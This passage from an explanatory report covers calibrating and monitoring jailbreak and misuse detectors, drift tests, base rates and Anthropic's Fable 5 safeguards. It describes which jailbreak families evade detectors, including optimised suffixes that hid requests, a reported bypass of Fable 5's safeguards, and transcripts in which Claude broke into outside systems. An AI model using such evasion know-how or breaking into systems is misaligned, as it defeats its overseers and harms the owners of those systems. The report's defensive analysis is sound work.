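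A small budget also requires a large calibration set because p(x) can't be lower than 1/(n + 1), which is about 0.5% for 200 prompts. With a budget of 0.1%, the gate couldn't flag anything until the company had 999 calibration prompts.

The final check needs even more prompts. The gate on Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged roughly 0.05% of traffic in its trial. To show with 95% confidence that the false-positive rate is below 0.05%, the company needs about 3/0.0005 = 6,000 harmless prompts without a false alarm. If there is one false alarm, it needs about 9,500 prompts in total.

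An acceptable gate can easily fail this test. If its true rate of false alarms is exactly 0.05%, it will raise three in 6,000 prompts on average, and it has only a 5% chance of raising none. Even a gate with a true rate of 0.01% has only a 55% chance of passing. If nearly all traffic is harmless, staff don't have to read all 6,000 prompts. They can treat the prompts the gate admits as harmless and read only the few it flags.

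### Curated prompts and real users

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, measured what happens when a developer calibrates on the wrong kind of harmless prompt. They tested four detectors that read a model's internal signals:

- MTK follows a prompt through the model's layers and checks how harmful and harmless reference prompts are ordered around it at each layer.
- GradSafe compares a prompt's gradients (roughly, the changes that training on it would make to the weights) with those of known safe and unsafe prompts.
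- HiddenDetect looks for signs of refusal in the activations.
- A linear probe learns from 800 harmful and 800 harmless prompts.

They also tested a perplexity filter, which uses only the text. They ran all five on four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, against twelve families of published jailbreaks, including translation into Zulu and persuasive rewording.

The researchers set thresholds to flag at most 5% of harmless prompts, using 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. They then applied the thresholds to harmless prompts from ToxicChat, which come from real users of a chatbot. The MTK detector flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of them, depending on the model. Of the 20 combinations of detector and model, 19 exceeded the 5% limit on ToxicChat, and 19 exceeded it on WildChat.

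Some excess is expected with only 200 calibration prompts. Tehabsim and colleagues calculate that chance alone could plausibly push the measured rate to about 9%, but most of the combinations were above that. For MTK, equally small samples of ToxicChat gave thresholds with fewer false alarms, so the size of the set was not the main problem. A better explanation is that the Dolly prompts had unusually low scores. The reference data for MTK and the probe included other Dolly prompts, so the calibration prompts looked especially familiar.

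A company can set a detector's threshold using real traffic. *SpecGuard* (2026) recommends this for its detector of backdoors (hidden triggers planted in a model), which measures how often the model accepts text drafted for it. The normal acceptance rate differs between mathematics, code and summaries, but the detector can still distinguish triggered prompts from normal ones, with an AUROC of 0.874 on the hardest kind of text. The paper concludes that the developer should keep the detector and adjust its threshold.

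*Beyond AUROC* reports a much larger drop in recall from moving the threshold. Recalibrating MTK on about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts brought its false-positive rate back to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but its average recall over the twelve families fell from 96.5% to 57.0% on Llama-2 and from 93.3% to 74.2% on Llama-3. Much of the earlier recall had come from a threshold that flagged too many prompts of every kind.

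Some attack families went almost undetected even though their AUROC was high. The clearest case is SAA, which wraps a request in a template and adds an optimised string of characters. On Llama-3, MTK had an AUROC of 0.918 for SAA but a recall of 0.002, or one prompt in 500. To see how, suppose every attack scores higher than 92% of harmless prompts but lower than the other 8%. The AUROC is then 0.92, but a threshold that flags 5% of harmless prompts catches none of the attacks.

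Scores can bunch together like this in practice. On Llama-2, MTK's recall for SAA was 11.4% when it flagged 5.4% of harmless prompts, and 100% when it flagged 7.6%. A company that saw only the AUROC, or only the result at 5%, would not know that it could catch every SAA prompt by accepting about two more percentage points of false alarms.

The published SAA prompts all share one underlying request, so the researchers built another set with 850 different requests. On Llama-3, MTK caught 0.7% of these prompts with the added string and 96.9% without it, so the string was preventing MTK from recognising most of the requests.

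The next table gives average recall over the twelve families after calibration on real users' prompts. Each range covers the four models.

| Detector | AUROC | Recall with a 5% budget | Recall with a 1% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MTK** | 0.91–0.96 | 55–74% | 13–37% |
| **GradSafe** | 0.79–0.95 | 35–70% | 18–22% |
| **HiddenDetect** | 0.59–0.93 | 9–53% | 1–27% |
| **Linear probe** | 0.88–0.95 | 40–71% | 19–42% |
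| **Perplexity filter** | 0.52–0.60 | 12–25% | 9–17% |

The linear probe on Llama-3 was the best internal detector with a 1% budget, at 41.6%. Tehabsim and colleagues warn against ranking the detectors by the results, because they had to adapt GradSafe for three of the models and HiddenDetect for all four.

The reference set also affects which attacks a detector catches. MTK's reference set contains 800 harmful and 800 harmless prompts. The researchers replaced 200 of the harmful ones with SAA-style prompts, recalibrated, and compared recall before and after.

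| Model | Recall on SAA | Average recall on the other 11 families |
|---|---|---|
| **Llama-2** | 4.0% → 70.6% | 61.0% → 56.4% |
| **Llama-3** | 0.2% → 100% | 78.5% → 72.7% |
| **Vicuna** | 1.1% → 100% | 56.3% → 49.2% |
| **Mistral** | 43.8% → 32.4% | 47.2% → 9.5% |

Swapping in ordinary harmful prompts did not raise recall on SAA for any of the models. Swapping in SAA examples raised it for three of them and modestly lowered recall on the other attack families, but for Mistral it lowered recall on SAA and the other families alike. A developer who adds examples of a new attack therefore has to retest the old attacks.

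Redrawing the reference set at random could change MTK's recall for SAA on Mistral from 0% to 100%. The random seeds in MTK's published settings ranked first or second out of about 50 by average AUROC on each model. Tehabsim and colleagues don't speculate about why those seeds ranked so high. A buyer should ask for results from several draws.

These results come from small models released in 2023 and 2024, and recall could differ on current ones. The attackers used published jailbreaks and didn't adapt to the detectors, which makes the low recall more worrying. But recall here measures the share of attack prompts caught, not the harm prevented. In a manual check of 40 replies that an automated judge had labelled harmful, only three met a stricter standard of usable harm. Detectors that read activations can also do better. Anthropic's probe, which had far more suitable training data, missed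 very few attacks on a stricter budget.

### Several detectors and one budget

The perplexity filter's average AUROC was no higher than 0.60 on any model, yet with a 1% budget it caught every SAA prompt on three of the four models. This is a good reason to run it alongside another detector and flag a prompt if either detector flags it.

The false alarms of several detectors add up, like those from the chunks of a long document. Leong notes that the combined false-positive rate lies between the largest individual rate and the sum of the rates. Three detectors at 1% each therefore flag between 1% and 3% of harmless prompts, or 2.97% if their errors are independent. To guarantee a total of at most 1%, the company can allow each detector a third of that, about 0.33%. But with 200 calibration prompts, p(x) is never below 0.5%, so none of the detectors could flag anything.

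The shares don't have to be equal. A company could give 0.8% to its guard model and 0.2% to a perplexity filter that it keeps for one kind of attack. A fixed division can also waste some of the budget. If the same odd prompts set off all three detectors, the combined rate will be close to 0.33%, and the company could have used lower thresholds. It can use the rest of the budget by calibrating the gate as a whole. For each prompt in a fresh harmless set, it takes the smallest of the three p-values as the score, and sets one threshold on it.

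A cascade like the gate on Claude Sonnet 4.5 refuses only exchanges that its probe has already escalated, so the budgets don't add together in this way. But the later classifier can't catch anything the probe misses.

### Watching for drift

A threshold that works at launch may not work a year later. In *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), Piet, Chow and colleagues trained a detector on the first month of a ten-month collection of prompts from 2023. Over the next nine months its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5%, because people kept inventing new jailbreaks.

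Retraining the detector every week on its own classifications, without new human labels, reduced the miss rate from 4% to 0.3% at a 0.1% false-positive rate. This worked because the jailbreaks changed gradually, so each version of the detector could detect most of the next week's attacks. Piet and colleagues say the method fails for completely new attacks, and they assume attackers don't know about the detector. Each retrained detector would need a new threshold.

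The simplest thing to monitor is how often the gate flags a prompt. If the billing company gets 10,000 harmless prompts a week and sets the threshold to flag 1% of them, it should expect about 100 flags a week, nearly always between 70 and 130. If there are 200 one week, something has changed, and staff can read the flagged prompts to find out whether the customers or the attackers are different. But the count won't reveal a new attack that the gate misses.

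Looking at all the scores can reveal more. Leong compares the latest 100 scores with a fixed reference sample and measures the largest gap between their cumulative distributions. For example, if 5% of reference scores are above 0.3 and 30% of recent ones are, the gap is at least 25 percentage points. Leong ran the monitor on 50 harmless streams and set the alarm level at the 97th percentile of their largest gaps.

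In 800 tests, the stream switched abruptly from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones, which made the change easy to detect. In 86.8% of the tests, the monitor raised an alarm after the switch and no alarm on a matching stream without a switch. With a window of 100 scores, the alarm came an average of about 40 prompts after the switch. In a simulation where only some of the prompts changed, at least 20% had to change for the monitor to detect it 80% of the time. A real attacker's prompts could make up a far smaller share.

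The monitor, like the gate, needs calibration on representative traffic. When Leong moved it from uniform harmless prompts to a mixture that included code, creative writing and long conversations, its false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating on the mixture reduced the rate to 2.6%.

Repeated checks create another problem. If the company runs a test every week with a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the results are independent, it has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. A betting test avoids this. An imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the scores have changed. After each prompt,

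new wealth = old wealth × (1 + η(q − ½))

where q is the share of familiar scores below the new one, and η is the size of the bet, chosen before the prompt arrives. If nothing has changed, q averages ½ and the bets are fair. The chance that the gambler's wealth *ever* reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however long the test runs. If scores rise so that q is 0.8 each time, a bet of η = 1 multiplies the wealth by 1.3, and the alarm goes off after 12 prompts.

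The company has to estimate q from a reference sample. Some older tests add each new score to that sample, so after a change the new prompts gradually come to look normal. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) keeps the sample fixed and charges the gambler a penalty to allow for its sampling error. With the simplest penalty and 95% confidence in the sample, the gambler can expect to profit only if the average of q moves by more than about 0.06 with 500 reference prompts, or 0.02 with 5,000. If the new prompts all score higher than any familiar prompt, they would have to make up more than about 12% or 4% of traffic, respectively.

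The penalty also drains the gambler's wealth during a long quiet period, which can delay the alarm when a change comes. Liu, Prinster and Orabona solve this by setting aside a little money for a new gambler at every step. After 4,000 to 8,000 quiet observations, their test detected changes two to five times faster than earlier tests. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) also keeps the reference fixed, but calculates the exact probability of each new rank given the earlier ones.

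*Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that ignores switches between known kinds of attack and flags only new kinds. It computes a p-value against each known kind, averages the evidence over the last ten prompts, and raises an alarm if no known kind fits for three steps in a row. It detected 45.8% of new attack methods, while a version that accumulated evidence over the whole history detected 64.8%. Neither version raised a false alarm on 1,835 streams of a single known kind of attack.

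When Qian and colleagues combined the ten-prompt monitor with Prompt Guard 2, so that either one could trigger a block, the share of successful attacks blocked rose from 30.4% to 37.4%. But their streams contained only attacks, so the results don't show how many ordinary customers the monitor would wrongly block. The billing company could use the monitor on prompts that staff have confirmed as attacks, to detect new attack methods.

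After an alarm, instead of collecting new labels, the company might give more weight to the old calibration prompts that most resemble the new traffic. Leong tried this with four safety classifiers. For three of them, the old and new prompts were so easy to tell apart that every old prompt received the same minimum weight, and the method changed almost nothing. Reducing the activations to 32 dimensions helped two of these three classifiers on one kind of change. But if the calibration set contains no Swahili, the company can't learn how the gate scores harmless Swahili by reweighting old prompts, and will need new examples that someone has checked.

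## Paying for false alarms and deciding what happens to a flagged prompt

A gate with a tiny false-positive rate can still be wrong almost every time it flags a prompt. Suppose an AI company serves 10 million prompts a day, 100 of them malicious, and its gate has 90% recall and a 0.05% false-positive rate. The gate catches 90 malicious prompts and flags about 5,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 2% of the prompts it flags are malicious. At a false-positive rate of 5%, it would flag about 500,000 harmless prompts, and only about one in 5,600 flagged prompts would be malicious.

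Better recall hardly changes this. If the gate caught all 100 malicious prompts at the 0.05% rate, about 98% of its alarms would still be false. For half the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to be about 1 in 110,000. To show that it had reached that rate, the company would have to run about 330,000 harmless prompts without a false alarm.

Test sets usually contain a far higher proportion of harmful prompts than real traffic does. In a preliminary test on synthetic data, Anthropic's classifier for questions about nuclear weapons caught 94.8% of the harmful exchanges and raised no false alarms. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct, which implies that roughly three-quarters of the test exchanges were harmful. If such a test had 100 harmless exchanges, raising no false alarms would show only that the false-positive rate is below about 3%. In the example above, a 3% rate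 would mean 300,000 false alarms a day.

### Who gets flagged

False alarms tend to affect the same people repeatedly. On his weblog, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes an estimate from the system card (a safety report) for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. A safeguard that limited help with building large language models would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If all organisations sent equal amounts of traffic and all the affected requests came from that 0.1%, the safeguard would affect at least 30% of those organisations' requests. The real share is probably lower, because organisations that build language models are likely to be heavy users, but still far above 0.03%.

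Scientists had a similar problem with the same model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes independent tests of Fable 5, including GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The model scored 93.18%, but only 55.56% when the testers counted refusals as failures, so the safeguards must have blocked about two in five questions on a standard exam. A chemist would see a much higher false-positive rate than someone who uses the model to plan holidays.

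NotInject, a benchmark from 2024, consists of 339 harmless prompts containing words that are common in prompt injections. The accuracy of leading detectors fell to about 60% on these prompts, close to guessing. In stress tests by Shire and Kim, their best detector similarly flagged 31% of harmless prompts on subjects such as security.

A gate's false alarms add to the model's own unnecessary refusals. OR-Bench, another benchmark from 2024, measures those refusals with 80,000 prompts that sound harmful but aren't. Models that refused more of the harmful prompts generally also refused more of the harmless ones.

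If the gate includes an OOD detector, speakers of less common languages can receive most of the false alarms. One detector flagged 98.4% of harmless Swahili messages before its developers repaired it. If such messages made up 0.1% of the 10 million prompts, that detector would add about 9,800 false alarms a day. That is almost twice as many as the gate raised before, but it would raise the overall false-positive rate by only a tenth of a percentage point. To notice such problems, a company has to measure the rate separately for each language and profession, which requires harmless examples from each.

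### What a false alarm costs under each action

Whether a given error rate is tolerable depends on what happens after a flag. Let p be the chance that a flagged prompt is malicious, H the harm that the action prevents if it is, and C the cost to the user if it isn't. The action is worthwhile if

p × H > (1 − p) × C

or, equivalently, if the number of false alarms per true alarm is less than H/C. In the opening example, there are about 56 false alarms for every true one at a false-positive rate of 0.05%, and about 5,600 at 5%. Refusing every flagged prompt at the higher rate makes sense only if stopping one malicious prompt is worth more than annoying 5,600 harmless users.

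Other actions change both H and C.

| Action | Cost of a false alarm | Effect on a real attack | What limits the number of flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Refuse** | The user gets no answer | Stops it, but shows the attacker what the gate blocks | Users' patience |
| **Send to a weaker model** | The user gets a worse answer | Stops it if the weaker model can't do the harmful task | The gap between the models |
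| **Send to a stronger check** | A short delay | Stops it only if the second check agrees | Computing cost |
| **Send to a human reviewer** | A long delay and some loss of privacy | Stops it if the reviewer recognises it | Staff hours |
| **Log only** | Some loss of privacy | Nothing at first, though the company may later ban the account | Capacity for later review |

There are milder options too. Anthropic can add instructions that steer Claude's reply, stop the reply, or act against the account. Before launching a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, the company found that it could help people produce spam, so it added an option to disable the tool for suspicious accounts while leaving them the rest of the product.

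Sending a prompt to a weaker model harms the user less than refusing it. If a worse answer does a tenth as much harm as no answer, and the weaker model stops attacks equally well, the company can accept ten times as many false alarms for the same total harm to users. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that the safeguards diverted to the older Claude Opus 4.8. The overall rate was 22.0%, so the safeguards must have diverted about 15% of the tasks. The diverted tasks may have been easier or harder than the others, so the difference of 5.2 percentage points is only a rough measure of the loss in quality.

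A weaker model is a sensible fallback when the danger comes from the model's ability, as with bioweapons. It is less useful when the gate flags a prompt because nobody has assessed the model in that context. If the billing company's detector flags a message in Swahili, a less capable model that nobody has tested in Swahili is no safer. The company would do better to pass the message to an employee who speaks the language.

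When people review the flagged prompts, the number of flags matters more than the false-positive rate. If each flag takes three minutes to read, 5,000 flags a day take 250 hours, or about 31 people working eight-hour shifts. A false-positive rate of 5% would require more than 3,000 people, each of whom would find a malicious prompt about once every 35 days, and few people could stay attentive that long. The billing company, with a rate of 1%, would have roughly 100 false alarms a week, which would take only five hours to read. It can therefore tolerate a false-positive rate 20 times that of the AI company in the example.

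Of the possible responses to a flagged prompt, logging allows by far the most flags. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts, mostly from the company's own tests and training, for cases in which Claude had broken into outside systems. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found four serious incidents, all of which the company already knew about. An input gate that refused 1.9% of prompts would turn away 190,000 a day in the example. Searching stored transcripts doesn't interrupt anyone, but it also can't prevent the incidents it finds.

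### Checking a flagged prompt again

A cascade, such as the gate on Claude Sonnet 4.5, uses the third action in the table. A false alarm at the first stage adds only some computation and a slight delay, so that stage can flag far more prompts than a company could reasonably refuse.

In an earlier version, Cunningham and colleagues used a small language model for the first stage instead of a probe. They set its threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks from internal testing, which sent about 10% of traffic to the second stage. The first classifier cost about a third as much to run as the second. If running the second classifier on one prompt costs one unit, screening 100 prompts costs about 33 units for the first stage and 10 for the second, compared with 100 for running the larger classifier on everything. The first stage made up about 77% of the total, so it was the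 obvious place to save money, and a linear probe later replaced it at almost no cost.

The table gives the results for four systems that the team tested, with computing costs relative to the oldest.

| System | Relative computing cost | Share of production traffic refused | Refusals per 10 million prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Separate classifiers for prompts and replies** | 100% | 0.073% | 7,300 |
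| **Single exchange classifier** | 150% | 0.038% | 3,800 |
| **Two-stage cascade** | 27.8% | 0.036% | 3,600 |
| **Cascade that starts with a probe** | 3.5% | 0.050% | 5,000 |

Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% that Anthropic reported for its first Constitutional Classifiers in 2025. In the example, refusals would fall from 38,000 a day to 5,000. The cascade probably accounts for little of that drop. The oldest system in the table, which has the same design as the 2025 one, already refused only 0.073%. Adding the first stage to the exchange classifier barely changed the refusal rate, and switching to a probe raised it. The measurements come from different models and perhaps different periods, so small differences may not mean much. The cascade's clear benefit is that it uses less compute.

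A cascade does not solve the base-rate problem either. If the first stage escalates 10% of traffic and catches 99 of the 100 malicious prompts, the second stage receives about a million prompts, of which 99 are malicious. Malicious prompts are then about ten times as common as before, but still only about 1 in 10,000, so the second stage has to clear nearly all of the benign prompts it receives.

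### Claude Fable 5

The most public test of these choices began on June 9, 2026, when Anthropic released Fable 5. The company had considered earlier models in this class too dangerous for general release because they could find and exploit software vulnerabilities. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, but with extra classifiers. These look for requests about cybersecurity or about biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Opus 4.8 answered the flagged requests, and the user got a notice each time.

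Anthropic made the classifiers broader than it wanted so that it could release the model sooner. Most requests about biology or chemistry went to Opus 4.8. In early data, the safeguards took effect in fewer than 5% of sessions.

That figure isn't comparable to the 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5, which is a hundred times lower, because Sonnet's gate covered a narrower set of topics and a session can include many exchanges. If each exchange independently had a 0.05% chance of a false flag, a session of 100 exchanges would have a 4.9% chance of at least one. For someone running an agent on a long task, though, the rate per session may be the one that matters. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) mentions users whose sessions stopped mid-task after harmless requests.

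Some of the early false alarms were hard to defend. When Understanding AI asked Fable 5 "What is protein?", the question triggered a downgrade, although it later received a normal answer (*Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*). Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher who had just joined Anthropic, praised the model but called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy".

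### Hidden and visible safeguards

Most of the anger concerned the safeguard on building language models, because users couldn't see it. Fable 5 would still answer a flagged request, but Anthropic would make the answer less useful by changing the prompt, altering the model's internal activations or slightly adjusting its weights. According to Goldman, the open-model researcher Nathan Lambert called this "appalling", and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, called it "secret sabotage". Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, complained that the safeguard would make the model less helpful to people who develop AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease.

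*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* makes a more technical objection. Anthropic aimed the safeguard at "frontier LLM development", such as building the systems that train large models, but this is very hard to distinguish from other AI research, including safety research. Even if the distinction were clear, the classifier would make mistakes, and Anthropic's earlier classifiers tended to flag too much.

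Anthropic reversed the policy within about a day and apologised. Users would now see when a flagged request went to Opus 4.8, and programs using the API would receive a reason for the refusal. In an explanation of its original choice that Willison reproduced, Anthropic said a visible safeguard takes time to build because people can probe it to find out what gets past it, so it has to be robust. The company said a hidden safeguard can have a narrower target, which allowed it to release the model quickly with very few false positives. A spokesperson told Goldman that users might see more false positives while the company refined the classifiers.

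This trade-off is real, but the harm from false alarms depends on whether users can see them as well as on how many there are. Someone who gets a visible false alarm can rephrase the question, use another model or complain, while someone who gets a hidden one may rely on a bad answer for weeks. Anthropic would also receive fewer of the reports of mistakes that it needs to improve the classifier. Once users know that hidden safeguards exist, anyone who gets a poor answer to a technical question has to wonder whether a safeguard caused it, even though the safeguard affects only 0.03% of traffic. Apologising was therefore the right decision, even though it means more false alarms.

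### Narrowing the safeguards

On June 12, the US government imposed export controls on both models after Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality. It restored Fable 5 on July 1 with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. According to Anthropic, the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

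The company then published its intended boundaries for cybersecurity. Anthropic divides requests into four groups:

- **Prohibited use**, such as writing ransomware. The classifiers should block all of it.
- **High-risk dual use**, such as penetration testing, in which a professional attacks a system with the owner's permission. The classifiers should block this too, until the company has better ways to identify legitimate users.
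- **Low-risk dual use**, such as scanning publicly accessible systems. Many of these requests should get through, but the classifiers still block a large fraction as a safety margin.
- **Benign use**, such as debugging or studying for a security certificate. The classifiers should allow it, and any block is probably a false alarm.

Under this scheme, some blocks that users experience as mistakes are deliberate. When the system sends a penetration tester's request to Opus, it is following the policy, so a more accurate classifier wouldn't help her. A published false-positive rate therefore depends on whether the company counts requests like hers as harmless.

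Anthropic changed its biology safeguards on August 7. It had spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in more detail. It also consulted experts and retrained the classifier on new data generated from the rules. In its tests, biology fallbacks across its products fell by about 85%. Questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology now mostly get through. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to another model, which by then was Opus 5, so professional biologists gained much less than patients and students.

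The 85% reduction in fallbacks doesn't show whether the new classifier still catches the dangerous requests. Suppose the old classifier had flagged 1,000 biology requests, 10 of them dangerous, and the new one would flag about 150 of those. If the 150 include all 10 dangerous requests, the company has removed about 850 false alarms without missing any of them. If they include only 5, recall has halved, but the reduction in fallbacks is the same. Anthropic checked that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but it published no recall figure. Moving a threshold would also have reduced fallbacks, but rewriting the rules and retraining at least gives the classifier a way to better separate dangerous requests from harmless ones.

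The next model, Fable 5.1, brought a similar change for cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that users of its programming tool, Claude Code, can expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. Part of the reduction comes from a policy change: Fable 5.1 is now allowed to look for software vulnerabilities, though not to write programs that exploit them. The same page also describes the change as 60% fewer false positives, but requests that Anthropic used to block on purpose and now allows were not classifier errors.

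### Asking who is asking

Whether a high-risk dual-use request is legitimate often depends on who sent it and who authorised the work. The prompt contains little reliable evidence of either, since a criminal can also claim to be a penetration tester. A provider can get this information by checking the user's identity, but not by improving the classifier.

Suppose 1 in 1,000 people who ask for a certain kind of exploit intends to misuse it, and vetting users reduces this to 1 in 100,000. A filter that flags every such request raises 999 false alarms for each malicious request from unvetted users, and 99,999 for each one from vetted users. If the company accepts up to 10,000 false alarms per malicious request caught, it should block these requests from unvetted users and allow them from vetted users, even though the prompts are identical.

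Anthropic runs two programs of this kind. Its Cyber Verification Program gives security professionals access to some models with fewer restrictions, and its Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved biologists access to Mythos 5.1. When Fable 5.1 launched, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations, so a biologist in Nairobi still faced the ordinary safeguards. Vetting also probably suits large institutions better than independent researchers or students, who find it harder to prove what their work is for.

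### Assessing the conversation afterwards

Since June 2026, Anthropic has also used a check that doesn't block anything, described in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026). After Claude replies, software adds a short instruction asking it to assess the conversation. Claude then states whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm is involved, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, and gives a one-sentence reason.

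The check needs little extra computation because Claude has just processed the conversation and the results are still in memory. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng) reports in *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！* (2026) that the check adds less than 2% to the computation, whereas some separate safety models need almost a quarter as much computation as the system they check. The user doesn't see the instruction or the assessment, and neither becomes part of the later conversation.

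On Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a 1% false-positive rate. These figures measure agreement with the stronger classifier, so they don't count harmful conversations that both missed. More capable models do better. Ifeng describes a comparison of four model sizes in which recall rose from about 16% for the smallest to 96% for the largest at the same false-positive rate.

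A 1% false-alarm rate would be far too high for refusals, since it would mean wrongly refusing 100,000 prompts a day in the opening example. It is acceptable for self-assessment because no decision rests on a single flag. According to Ifeng, Anthropic groups the flags by organisation every night and refers accounts with several high-priority flags in one day to its safety staff.

Suppose a harmless customer sends 100 messages a day and each has an independent 1% chance of being flagged. She gets one flag a day on average, and her chance of getting ten or more in a day is less than one in 10 million. Someone who sends 50 harmful messages a day will get about 39 flags if the check catches 78% of them. A company that reviews only accounts with at least ten flags in a day will review the second customer and almost never the first.

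Real errors aren't independent. A crime novelist or a penetration tester may trigger dozens of false flags in an afternoon, so false alarms again fall on particular professions. But these flags lead to an employee reading some of their conversations, which most of them would probably prefer to losing access, though the novelist may still object. This kind of monitoring requires keeping records, and Anthropic at first required that all traffic on Fable 5 be kept for 30 days, including traffic from business customers who had previously arranged for it to store nothing. It later developed a system that keeps the data on the customer's own servers and leaves any human review to the customer by default.

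The results so far suggest that the check is useful against large-scale abuse. Ifeng reports that it uncovered more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single customer, which Anthropic reported to the US authorities' partner organisation for such cases. In September, it led the company to a group that was using Claude Code to automate romance and investment scams. The check can't stop an attacker who needs only one answer, because he already has it by the time anyone reads the flag. Using self-assessment to block replies immediately wouldn't solve this, since it reduced attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54% in tests.

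### When more false alarms are worth it

Anthropic defends the broad safeguards on Fable 5 by citing the scale of the possible harm. The company's tests suggested that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, and harmful requests can look like ordinary research. Making a live vaccine, for example, requires growing the germ that causes the disease. If the classifier can't tell harmful requests from legitimate ones, it has to block both or allow both.

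All the numbers here are invented. Suppose that raising the false-positive rate from 0.05% to 5% raises recall from 90% to 99%. In the opening example, the gate then catches nine more malicious prompts a day and flags 495,000 more harmless ones, or 55,000 extra false alarms for each extra catch. If a false alarm costs the user $1 in lost time, each extra catch costs $55,000. If a successful attack would cause $1 trillion in damage, the higher false-positive rate pays for itself as long as more than about 1 in 18 million of the extra malicious prompts caught would otherwise have led to such an attack.

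That is a low bar, and the most dangerous topics may well meet it. But the calculation includes a rare disaster on one side and only the average inconvenience of a false alarm on the other. Blocking research can, in rare cases, also have very large costs. If 1 in 100 million false alarms delayed a treatment worth $100 billion, the average false alarm would cost about $1,000, and the bar would rise to about 1 in 18,000. Nobody knows the probability of either outcome to within a factor of a thousand. Anthropic believes AI's greatest opportunity to do good is in biology and medicine, so it can't treat the cost of blocked research as negligible.

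Accepting more false alarms also improves safety less if an attacker can get the same help elsewhere. After the Amazon report in June, Anthropic found that several less capable models, including some from other companies, could identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. Anthropic also said the bypass had exposed only routine defensive work. It still trained a classifier to block that behaviour, which caused more false alarms for programmers. The classifier may have been necessary to get the export controls lifted, but it is a weak example of preventing a catastrophe. The extra recall gained by accepting more false alarms may also be smaller in practice than in tests, because the people most able to do serious harm are likely to be the best at disguising their requests.

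On balance, the case for a wide margin seems good for biology at launch, when the harm could be irreversible and the company had no narrower classifier ready. Most users kept the full model, and those who triggered the safeguards still got an answer from Opus and knew why. The case is much weaker for routine coding, and it weakens everywhere over time, because a company that leaves a temporary margin in place has less reason to narrow it.

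A developer can also delay release. In August, Anthropic said that delay was the alternative to Fable 5's broad biology classifier, and estimated that users would have lost weeks or months of access. By the end of November, Eadicicco reported, the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that AI development has to slow down enough to stay safe, though he considers stopping it infeasible and undesirable. For an ordinary user, an unreleased model is the same as one whose gate flags every prompt, so delay blocks at least as much legitimate use as any classifier could.

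## Testing the gate against people who adapt to it

Each time a gate refuses a prompt, the sender learns something about what it blocks and can try again. Recall on a fixed set of attacks doesn't account for this, because it is an average over the set, and an adaptive attacker needs only one prompt that works. Suppose a gate misses 1% of the attacks in a test set, and someone sends variations that each have an independent 1% chance of getting through. The chance of at least one success is 63% after 100 tries and 95% after 300. A person who learns from the refusals should do better than that, and can often reuse a successful approach for other requests.

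Fixed sets also go out of date. They mostly contain attacks that worked on some earlier model, and the developer may have trained the gate on those attacks or similar ones. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (*The Attacker Moves Second*, 2025) used adaptive attacks to bypass twelve published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Fomin treats adaptive tests and his own tests on held-out datasets as complementary, because a classifier can perform well on data from a new source and still fail against a determined attacker.

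### What a test has to specify

A success rate means little without the number of attempts. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests run by the AI security company Gray Swan, gives the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards. For OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, the figure for chemical weapons is 1.4%. If each attempt had the same independent chance, someone who made 50 attempts would succeed about half the time. The true chance over 50 attempts could be lower if a few requests easily get past the safeguards and the rest never do, or higher if the attacker learns from earlier attempts. The single-attempt rate is useful for comparing models, but it doesn't predict whether a persistent attacker will succeed.

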